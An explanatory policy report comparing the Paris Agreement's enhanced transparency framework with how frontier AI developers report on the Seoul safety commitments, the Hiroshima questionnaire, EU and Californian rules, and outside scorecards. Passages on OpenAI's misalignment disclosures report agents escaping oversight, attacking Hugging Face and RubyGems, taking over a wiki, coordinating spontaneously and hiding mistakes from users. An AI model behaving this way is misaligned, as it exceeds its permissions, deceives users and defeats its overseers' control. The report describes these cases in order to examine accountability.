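# The Paris Agreement's transparency framework as a template for reporting on AI commitments

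## What do AI summit commitments and Paris climate pledges have in common?

The Paris Agreement is a climate treaty that governments adopted in December 2015. Every country that joins sets its own climate target and must report on its emissions and progress in a common format. Experts check the report, and other countries can ask questions about it. Article 13 of the treaty established this system, which is called the enhanced transparency framework.

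Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made promises that look rather like Paris climate pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI organisations agreed to write and publish their own policies for managing severe risks. There is no system like the Paris Agreement's for checking what they have done since. Whether parts of the Paris system could fill that gap depends first on how alike the two kinds of promise are.

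### The Paris bargain

The Paris Agreement followed the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, under which industrialised countries took on binding emissions targets that they had negotiated together. Many missed their targets, and the United States never ratified the protocol. According to *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), the US refusal essentially defeated the protocol's aims.

The Paris negotiators let each country set its own target. Article 4 of the *Paris Agreement*, a treaty under the UN's 1992 framework convention on climate change (UNFCCC), requires each country to prepare and communicate a nationally determined contribution (NDC), which is its climate target and plan. A new NDC is due every five years, and a secretariat records them in a public registry. Each one is supposed to go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but the country decides how high that is.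 Countries don't have to hit their targets, but they must pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" them. The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that this freedom helped bring in more countries, and the treaty now has over 190 parties.

What a country cannot choose is whether to report. Reporting and review are binding legal obligations, as the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an American think tank, stresses in C2ES's *The Enhanced Transparency Framework*, although developing countries get some flexibility in how they meet them. The cycle has four steps:

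1. Every two years the country submits a biennial transparency report (BTR), which covers its emissions and its progress towards its NDC. The first BTRs were due at the end of 2024.
2. An international team of experts checks the report against the reporting rules and points out where it could improve. This is the technical expert review.
3. Other countries put questions, in writing and then in an open session where the country presents its progress. The treaty's name for this step is the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress (FMCP).
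4. Every five years, beginning in 2023, all the parties take stock of their collective progress towards the treaty's goals. The result of this global stocktake informs the next round of NDCs.

The Paris Agreement does not fine countries that fall short. Article 13 calls for a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" system, and the compliance committee that Article 15 creates is also non-punitive. A country that promises or delivers little faces political pressure instead. The Harvard International Review describes three ways this pressure can fail: some states set goals they cannot reach, others promise too little because they expect no consequences, and a state with failings of its own may hesitate to draw attention to anyone else's. That hesitation matters a good deal for any system in which peers question one another.

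### The Seoul commitments

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The second, in Seoul, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. The text survives in an unofficial copy in a public archive of AI policy documents, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its first signatories were:

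- from the United States, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI;
- from elsewhere, Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), and Zhipu.ai (China).

More companies joined the Seoul commitments later. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists additions up to 7 February 2025. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, put the total at 20 in April 2025, including the chip maker NVIDIA. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the Seoul ones.

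The text groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. The only deliverable with a deadline was a safety framework, due by the next summit, in France. The framework is a published policy on which severe risks the company tests for, which thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches them.

| Outcome | No. | What the organisation undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | I | Assess a model's risks across its life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
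| | II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model comes |
| | III | Explain how it will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to carry out I to IV |
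| Accountability | VI | Adhere to I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources |
| Transparency | VII | Tell the public how it is implementing I to VI, with exceptions |
| | VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework |

A reporting system would have to build on the commitments' wording on transparency. Commitment VII lets a company withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company makes that judgement itself. It should still share fuller information with "trusted actors" such as its home government, "as appropriate". Under Commitment VIII, a company explains how outsiders are involved "if at all", so it could acceptably answer that they are not. When a company changes its approach, it promises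 to explain the change and its reasons "through public updates".

AGORA's copy of the text sets no reporting dates beyond the first framework, specifies no common format, and assigns nobody to collect or check what companies publish. Read literally, it would accept a blog post as a public update. Many frameworks did soon follow, and not only from American companies. Wildeford points to one from G42 in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

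### What Paris and New Delhi added

The Paris summit of February 2025, which its hosts had renamed the AI Action Summit, mattered to developers mostly as the deadline set at Seoul. About 60 of the more than 100 countries present signed its closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A harsh column in the Taipei Times (2025) said the 799-word statement did almost nothing for safety and dealt more with economic opportunity than with the measures of earlier summits. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, likewise described a turn from caution to boosterism.

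At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments alongside four Indian firms, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The commitments contain two voluntary pledges. One is to work together on evidence about how people use AI, to support policymaking, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The other concerns how well AI performs across languages and cultures.

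Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) classed the two pledges as safety commitments, which seems generous, since neither deals with severe risks, thresholds or safety frameworks. They fit a shift that Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces across the summits, from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to real-world impact in New Delhi. The usage pledge is at least a promise to produce information. But the Seoul text is still the one to report against if developers are to account for how they handle dangerous capabilities.

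### Where the likeness holds and where it stops

A developer's safety framework is roughly equivalent to a country's NDC. Developers and countries each promise to have one, and they decide for themselves what goes in it. Neither faces a formal penalty for falling short, so any force the promise has comes from other people knowing about it.

The two differ in how they treat revisions. The Paris Agreement lets a country adjust its NDC at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", so it at least specifies that changes should make the pledge more ambitious. The Seoul text allows for approaches that "may evolve", so a company that loosens a threshold and publishes its reasons has arguably kept its commitment.

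The larger differences start with who makes the promise. Only states and regional organisations of states, such as the European Union, can join the Paris Agreement. The treaty places heavy emphasis on national sovereignty because no authority stands above a state. A company is subject to a government that could make its voluntary reports a legal requirement. Companies also compete directly. If AI developers questioned one another as countries do, each would be exposing itself to commercial rivals, who would have their own reasons to ask questions or keep quiet.

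Reporting is also more binding under the Paris Agreement, since a country that submits no BTR breaches a treaty, while a developer that publishes nothing breaks a voluntary promise. But the treaty duty lasts only as long as a country remains a member, and Donald Trump has taken the United States out of the agreement twice.

Measurement may be the hardest problem. Countries count their emissions in tonnes of greenhouse gas, using methods accepted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, so the figures can be compared between countries and added up for the stocktake. AI developers have no such unit, and the Seoul text lets them base a threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or something else, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. If two companies each report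 that their models stayed within their thresholds, a reader can't tell from this which model is more dangerous.

Tests of dangerous capabilities do not yet provide the missing unit of measurement. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call such evaluations an immature science because rewording a prompt can change a model's score significantly, and a high score does not necessarily mean danger. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

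The closest AI equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide is training compute, the number of elementary calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Compute can be counted, but the thresholds for regulation in the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. Compute is also only an input. It tends to correlate with capability, which can correlate with risk, whereas carbon dioxide warms the planet directly.

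Finally, AI changes much faster than a national energy system. Two-year reports and five-year targets suit power stations and forests. For AI, Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise compute thresholds as often as "every couple of months", because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. The Seoul and New Delhi summits were 21 months apart, which is less than one Paris reporting cycle. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists speed as one reason AI is harder to govern than the climate, along with a wider variety of actors and more immediate competition.

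### Who has proposed copying the climate talks

According to the Harvard International Review, most experts who compare AI governance with climate governance want an AI counterpart to the IPCC rather than to the Paris Agreement. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, treats the IPCC's repeated scientific assessments as a blueprint. Such a body would tell governments what is known about AI risks, which is a different job from checking whether a particular company had kept a particular promise.

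Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, does want a treaty-like framework. Palacio (2026), in *What AI Governance Demands*, an essay that also ran as Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, admires the mixture of voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates and reliable measurement. Her "AI Paris Agreement" would contain:

- common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny and shared evaluation standards;
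- mandatory incident reporting;
- protection of model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) and rules for deployment in sensitive sectors;
- independent testing of systems that pose risks to cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decision-making.

Political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments. Much of this goes well beyond what countries accepted in 2015. Palacio openly takes the stricter parts from nuclear non-proliferation, arguing that testing and verification have to make up for weak trust.

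*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From the Paris Agreement* (2026) stays closer to the Paris Agreement. It argues that imposing goals on states does not increase participation and that leaving them completely free to set their own does not produce results, so it proposes a hybrid of voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared global goals. States would phase in the agreement, developing countries would get allowances and technical help, and separate layers would cover separate domains.

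Perlo, an AI policy analyst, draws nearly the opposite lesson. The climate conferences began in 1995 but did not produce the Paris Agreement until 2015. He calls it meager, and its core emissions provisions are not binding. Governments do not have that long to act on AI, he argues, so the next summit should at the very least open serious discussions on binding, enforceable agreements, even before scientists agree on the risks. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect because national security weighs more heavily on AI and a few countries control most of the advanced computing power. Both differences make a binding agreement harder to reach.

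*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) makes the most modest proposal and the one closest to the enhanced transparency framework. It borrows from the climate conferences mainly for the choice of hosts, with countries bidding and regions taking turns. It also recommends meetings of officials and technical experts between the annual summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments, and a small permanent team to pass knowledge from one host to the next. Governments would form the core group for advanced AI. The leading companies would also take part, perhaps only as observers, so the organisations that made the Seoul commitments could be present when governments reviewed them.

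## What do frontier AI developers already report?

Although the Seoul commitments set no common format, frontier AI developers already report a good deal. Some of this reporting is voluntary, and some is now required by law in the European Union and California. One channel has a common questionnaire and a yearly cycle. A system modelled on the Paris Agreement would have to add to what this reporting provides.

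### Safety frameworks and system cards

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework for severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, shows six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices. NVIDIA published its framework late, after an earlier version of the list had shown it without one.

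A framework sets out policy, so readers need a model's system card to find out whether that model has reached a threshold. Developers publish the card when they release the model, and it describes what the model can do, how they tested it and which safeguards they added.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) gives examples of such results. OpenAI found that its o1-preview and o1-mini models reached its "medium" risk threshold because they could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats. It judged that another system, deep research, came close to giving novices meaningful help before OpenAI added safeguards. Anthropic ran trials to see how useful novices found Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

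System cards are the closest AI equivalent to a country's biennial transparency report because they give results as well as intentions. But each company chooses its own tests and how much to publish, and the Seoul commitments don't require it to run the same tests on its next model.

OpenAI added another kind of report in September 2026, two months after its agents got around internal controls and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. The company says it will regularly publish cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour it did not intend or authorise. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026), these include unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between systems. Cases can come from any stage between development and public use, and need not have caused harm.

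OpenAI's first six reports on AI misbehavior include a model that hid its mistakes from users and another that posted a document online in order to cite it. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the reports do not cover every case it knows about and do not show how often such behavior occurs.

### Reports that the law requires

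Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe. A company can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) describes the code as a co-regulatory instrument that many stakeholders developed under the EU AI Office's lead. Signing is voluntary, but Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, expect signatories to face fewer audits and easier requests for information.

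The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to have. Before releasing such a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a model report covering the risks it identified, the tests it ran, the safeguards it added and its reasons for thinking the release acceptable. For its most capable models, the company must send an update at least every six months. The public gets at most a summary of the report, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risk.

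The code is also stricter about thresholds than the Seoul text. In the clause that METR quotes, a company's risk tiers must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the company's model has not yet reached.

California passed its own law, SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) records. A large frontier developer must now "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must also:

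- publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, by default every three months;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

California's requirement that large developers "comply with" their own frameworks goes further than the Paris Agreement. A developer that ignores its framework breaks Californian law, whereas a country that misses its NDC breaches no treaty duty. The developer can still loosen its framework beforehand if it explains the change.

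New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours.

The table compares these channels with the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire run for the G7 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Channel | Who reports | On what | How often | To whom | Public? | Fixed format? |
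|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories by December 2025 | Policy on severe risks | When the company chooses | Anyone | Yes | No |
| System cards | Developers that choose to | One model's abilities, tests and safeguards | Usually at release | Anyone | Yes | No |
| Hiroshima framework | 25 organisations in the first year | Practices across the organisation | Yearly | OECD | In full | Common questions, with free text and, since May 2026, many tick-boxes |
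| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | One model's risks and safeguards | Before release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | EU AI Office | Summary at most | Required contents |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Framework, new models, internal use, incidents | Framework reviewed yearly; otherwise at release, quarterly or after an incident | The public and a state office | Framework and release reports only | Required contents |
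| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Framework, incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | The public and the state | Framework, but not incident reports | Required contents |

The Hiroshima framework is the closest existing equivalent to the Paris system because it is the only one that uses the same questions for every participant and publishes all the answers.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

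The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in May 2023 and by the end of that year had a code of conduct listing 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. They then asked the OECD for a way to monitor who was applying it. The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, and the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that had pledged to complete it.

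The OECD published the first 19 reports that spring and analysed 20 in a study later in the year. The total reached 25 by the end of the first year. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French business publication Alliancy, calls this modest for an initiative of the world's leading economies.

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections:

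1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
2. how it manages them and keeps its systems secure;
3. what it publishes about its advanced AI systems;
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents;
5. how it lets people know that content comes from AI;
6. what research on safety and social risks it funds or carries out;
7. what it does to spread the benefits of AI.

The first four overlap with the Seoul commitments, but the last three fall well outside them. A company could write at length about watermarks and school programmes without discussing a dangerous capability.

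Participants answered in free text, with no page limit. The OECD expected them to go beyond yes or no and explain their methods.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has left no question blank and that its links work, but they do not assess or verify the substance of its answers.

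An organisation that completes the questionnaire and commits to the code may appear on the OECD's website under the HAIP brand, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation that stops reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its own submission. The last ground could be a strong one, but the staff don't check the substance of submissions, so a journalist, researcher or former employee would presumably have to bring a case to their attention.

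### Why the answers were hard to compare

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, is the fullest outside study of the first round. It draws on the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people in the AI community, and interviews with some of the framework's designers and users. Nine of the reporting organizations came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

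The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote as developers of AI, six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), and the rest from some other perspective. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Two companies may both answer the same question properly, one by describing its corporate ethics committee and the other by describing the tests on its latest model, but a reader can't tell from those answers which company handles risk better.

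The wording of the questions made this worse, because many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which companies could satisfy by saying they had a policy. On privacy, for example, organisations confirmed they had policies but rarely described how they removed personal details from training data. Most did not separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They wrote about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but seldom gave error rates or test scores.

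About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. This saves work for a company that already publishes system cards, but a linked page can change or disappear, and then nobody can compare this year's answer with last year's.

The finding most relevant to frontier developers is that some of the companies with the most staff and under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller ones. They pointed to their own policies and system cards but were vague about how these worked in practice. Bogen and colleagues suggest that such companies use an open-ended format to choose what outsiders see.

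The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the first 20 reports, accepts that comparability was "sometimes limited". It defends the loose definition of advanced AI that caused this, because that definition let small teams take part alongside the makers of the largest models. Participants objected strongly to ranking the reports. They argued that a ranking could penalise honesty, since a company that admitted a weakness would score below one that kept quiet.

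The objection came up at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, where academics who had interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants presented a draft scoring system and several attendees rejected it. The academics' account, the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, recommends giving participants credit for openness when they report and keeping any evaluation qualitative.

This argument has some merit, and countries insisted on a "non-punitive" system in Article 13 for similar reasons. But a company that does unusually well gains little from reporting if nobody can tell that it did, and Bogen and colleagues point out that firms may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the questionnaire later submitted a report.

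Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report clarified who was responsible for what and got technical, legal and executive staff talking to one another. These benefits are distinct from accountability and don't depend on outsiders reading the report.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven sections and cuts the numbered questions from 39 to 31, although many of these have several parts. The main changes are:

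- **Tick-boxes.** Most questions now begin with a list of possible practices, and free text follows. The one on secure testing offers 15 measures, from isolated test environments to limits on internet access.
- **Roles.** Organisations say whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy them, and symbols mark the questions recommended for each.
- **Agents.** New questions cover AI systems that plan and act with some autonomy, including how the organisation can interrupt them.
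- **Summit commitments.** One question asks how an organisation defines the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable", with a footnote to the Seoul commitments. Two items take up the New Delhi pledges on usage data and on testing in different languages.

The tick-boxes partly solve the comparison problem. Anyone can now count how many model developers use independent red teams, or how many say that a national AI safety institute took part. The boxes are less useful for judging whether a practice works. According to The Standard, OpenAI's July incident involved models that broke out of a contained test environment. A company could tick "isolated and secure test environments" in good faith shortly before having a similar incident.

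Several of the gaps that Bogen and colleagues identified remain. They wanted participants to say whether an independent auditor had checked any of their answers, who the auditor was and what it found. Version 2.0 has no such question. They also wanted more numbers. The new form has a field for "metrics used", but an organisation can name its measures there without giving the results.

For the Seoul commitments, the most serious omission is that none of the form's 31 questions covers whether a model has reached a threshold in the past year or what the company did about it. The form does cover how a company sets its thresholds, and a company without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead. It is as if countries had to explain how they chose their climate targets but did not have to report their emissions.

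More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form by its launch, according to OECD (2026). They include Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which both pledged in 2025, are not on the list, nor are Meta and xAI. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time. The OECD will use submissions that arrived by 1 September 2026 in its next review.

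The OECD's stated aim for version 2.0 was to bring in small and medium-sized businesses, and the announcement describes the new reach as extending "beyond large model developers". That aim suits a general code of conduct, but it helps less with comparing the few companies that build the most capable models.

### Scoring companies from public documents

No official body assesses these reports, so outsiders have done it. The simplest assessment checked who had met the deadline set at Seoul. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, compared the policies of the 16 original signatories with their promises and published its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, just after the Paris summit. It found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment. This demanding standard puts Meta, which had published a framework, in the same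 group as Mistral AI, which had not.

METR checked each of the 12 published frameworks for nine elements. It had a stake in the result because it had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, but it quotes the passages it relies on, so readers can check its judgement.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
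| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | |

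The elements that every framework contains are mostly the easiest for a company to promise. The two halting conditions matter more, because Commitment IV of the Seoul text commits companies, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Only six of the 12 frameworks had both conditions: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These counts date from December 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

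Even where two frameworks share an element, they may define it differently. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological risk if it enables a novice with a basic technical background to create a known threat. Microsoft uses "High" for meaningful help to someone of medium skill, such as a person with a science education, and "Critical" for a model that significantly lowers the barriers for someone of low skill. OpenAI's novice could fit either of Microsoft's skill categories, so the two companies could test the same model, get the same result and report different risk levels.

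Three other scorecards are broader. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which checks companies' disclosures against 100 indicators. Its December 2025 edition gave 13 companies an average of about 40 points, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed both the indicators and the mix of companies. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM is also one of the Seoul signatories without a framework for severe risks, so a company can be very open about its models without having done what it promised.

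The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

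That last result can't be compared directly with METR's table, in which 11 of 12 frameworks cover the security of model weights, because METR counted promises while Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence of conduct. A company may score zero because its security is poor or because it keeps its security arrangements private, which it has good reason to do. Nobody can tell which from public documents, so an evaluator would need access to the company to find out.

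Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, is building a public platform to record what organisations do about responsible AI, including actions that come out of international summits. It plans to open the platform in spring 2027 and publish an independent assessment every year. The organisations will document their own actions, so the assessors may run into the same difficulty.

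Public documents are weakest on events that a company has decided not to mention. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. The company replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Standard adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. An assessment that summer based only on OpenAI's own publications could not have taken the wiki episode into account.

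## What must countries report, and what do the common tables add?

Omissions are easier to spot in countries' reports under the Paris Agreement than in AI companies' documents, because the Agreement's reporting rules list in advance what a country must report and require a code wherever a number is missing from the emissions tables. UNFCCC negotiators agreed these rules in Katowice, Poland, in 2018, as decision 18/CMA.1. According to C2ES, the rules replaced separate requirements for developed and developing countries with a single set.

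### What a report contains

A BTR has five main chapters:

| Chapter | What goes in it | Who has to report | Common tables? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions inventory | Greenhouse gases released and absorbed, by source and year | Every country | Yes |
| Progress towards the NDC | The target, indicators, policies and projections | Every country | Yes |
| Climate impacts and adaptation | Risks, plans and results | Nobody, though every country should | No |
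| Support provided | Finance, technology and training for developing countries | Developed countries; other donors should | Yes |
| Support needed and received | The same, from the recipient's side | Nobody, though developing countries should | Yes |

The least developed countries and small island states may submit any of this at their own discretion.

The verb in each rule determines how binding it is. "Shall" creates an obligation, "should" expresses a firm expectation but not an obligation, and "may" leaves the choice to the country. Reviewers issue a recommendation for a problem with a "shall" item and an encouragement for a problem with any other item.

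Some obligations are qualified. Each country "shall" estimate how much its climate policies have cut emissions, but only "to the extent possible", so it is hard to say when a country that leaves out the estimate has broken the rule. Even specialists can confuse the levels of obligation. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Countries’ First Biennial Transparency Reports Review* (2026) states that developing countries are required to report the support they receive, whereas the rules say they "should".

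### The emissions inventory

The inventory is the most tightly specified chapter. It covers seven greenhouse gases and five sectors: energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste. The figures start in 1990 and end no more than two years before the report.

Countries must use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines. For many sources, they multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor. For example, they multiply the tonnes of coal burned in power stations by the carbon dioxide released per tonne. The simplest method, tier 1, uses default factors from the guidelines, while higher tiers use more detailed national data. A country should use the recommended tier for its largest sources. If it lacks the resources, it may use tier 1, but it must document why.

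All countries then convert the other gases into their carbon dioxide equivalent, using the same IPCC values for how much each gas warms the planet over 100 years. Countries should list emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping separately, so they don't count towards any country's total.

The rules name five principles of quality and leave the definitions to the IPCC guidelines. In plain terms, they are:

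- Transparency: outsiders can see how the country arrived at its figures. The country must report its methods, assumptions and data sources.
- Accuracy: the estimates are neither too high nor too low, as far as anyone can judge. The country must estimate its margin of error, and it should check its figure for burning fuel against a second, simpler calculation.
- Completeness: the inventory covers every relevant source and gas, or explains what is missing.
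- Consistency: the country uses the same methods for every year, so a change in the figures reflects a change in emissions.
- Comparability: the country uses the same methods and categories as everyone else.

An inventory can do well on one principle and badly on another. For example, if a country multiplies a rough guess about the size of its cattle herd by a default factor and explains that it did so, it has been transparent about a figure that may be quite inaccurate.

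### How the tables show what is missing

Countries adopted the common tables in Glasgow in 2021, in decision 5/CMA.3, which appears in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2022). Countries fill in the tables electronically. In the emissions tables, each row is a source of emissions or a sink that absorbs them, and the country enters figures for each gas in as much detail as it can. Where it has no figure, it must enter a notation key.

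| Key | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Not occurring: the activity does not take place in the country | Coal mining in a country with no mines |
| NA | Not applicable: the activity takes place but does not emit this gas | Cement-making, for refrigerant gases |
| NE | Not estimated: there may be emissions, but the country has not calculated them | Methane from a few small abandoned wells |
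| IE | Included elsewhere: the figure is in another row | Fishing-boat fuel counted under shipping |
| C | Confidential: the figure would reveal protected information | Emissions from a chemical's only manufacturer |
| FX | Flexibility: a developing country is applying a relaxed rule | A gas the country cannot yet measure |

A blank cell could mean any of these, and so could a loosely worded answer in a questionnaire. For example, TELUS Digital answered "not applicable" in its Hiroshima report where a country filling in the Paris tables would write "not occurring".

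The rules also limit how much a country can leave out as "not estimated" on the grounds that it is insignificant. A single source must be likely to emit less than 0.05% of the national total (excluding land use) or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower, and all such sources together must stay below 0.1% of that total. For a country that emits 200 million tonnes a year, the limits are 100,000 tonnes for one source and 200,000 tonnes altogether. Once a country has estimated a source, it must keep reporting it for as long as the emissions continue, even if the figure becomes embarrassing.

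A country may combine figures to protect business or military secrets, so that the public sees only the combined figure. It must still give the expert reviewers information on the methods, assumptions and sources behind the subcategories it has merged.

Notation keys show that a figure is missing but not how large it is, and a country using NE makes its own rough estimate of whether the source is small enough to skip. The keys also work only if someone has already drawn up the list of rows. The IPCC guidelines provide that list for greenhouse gases, but a source that nobody has thought of has no row in which to enter NE.

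### Flexibility for developing countries

A developing country that cannot meet a particular rule may apply a weaker version, provided that the rules offer one. It decides for itself whether it needs to. In return it has to name the provision, briefly explain what it lacks the capacity to do, and give its own estimate of when it will improve. The main options are:

| Item | Standard rule | Relaxed version |
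|---|---|---|
| Gases | Seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any others in the NDC, in carbon trading or in earlier reports |
| Years covered | Every year from 1990 | The NDC's reference year or period, then every year from at least 2020 |
| Most recent year | No more than two years before the report | Three years |
| Margin of error | A numerical estimate | A discussion in words for the largest sources, if data for a calculation are lacking |
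| Insignificant source | Below 0.05% of the total or 500,000 tonnes | Below 0.1% or 1 million tonnes |
| Projections | Required | Encouraged |

This arrangement lets a country submit a partial report without presenting it as complete. In 13 of the 23 first BTRs that the Commonwealth Secretariat reviewed, the country used flexibility. South Africa and Trinidad and Tobago applied it most widely. Brunei Darussalam started its figures in 2010 because it could check their quality from that year on. Pakistan used it for its records of support received, which the rules didn't require it to report.

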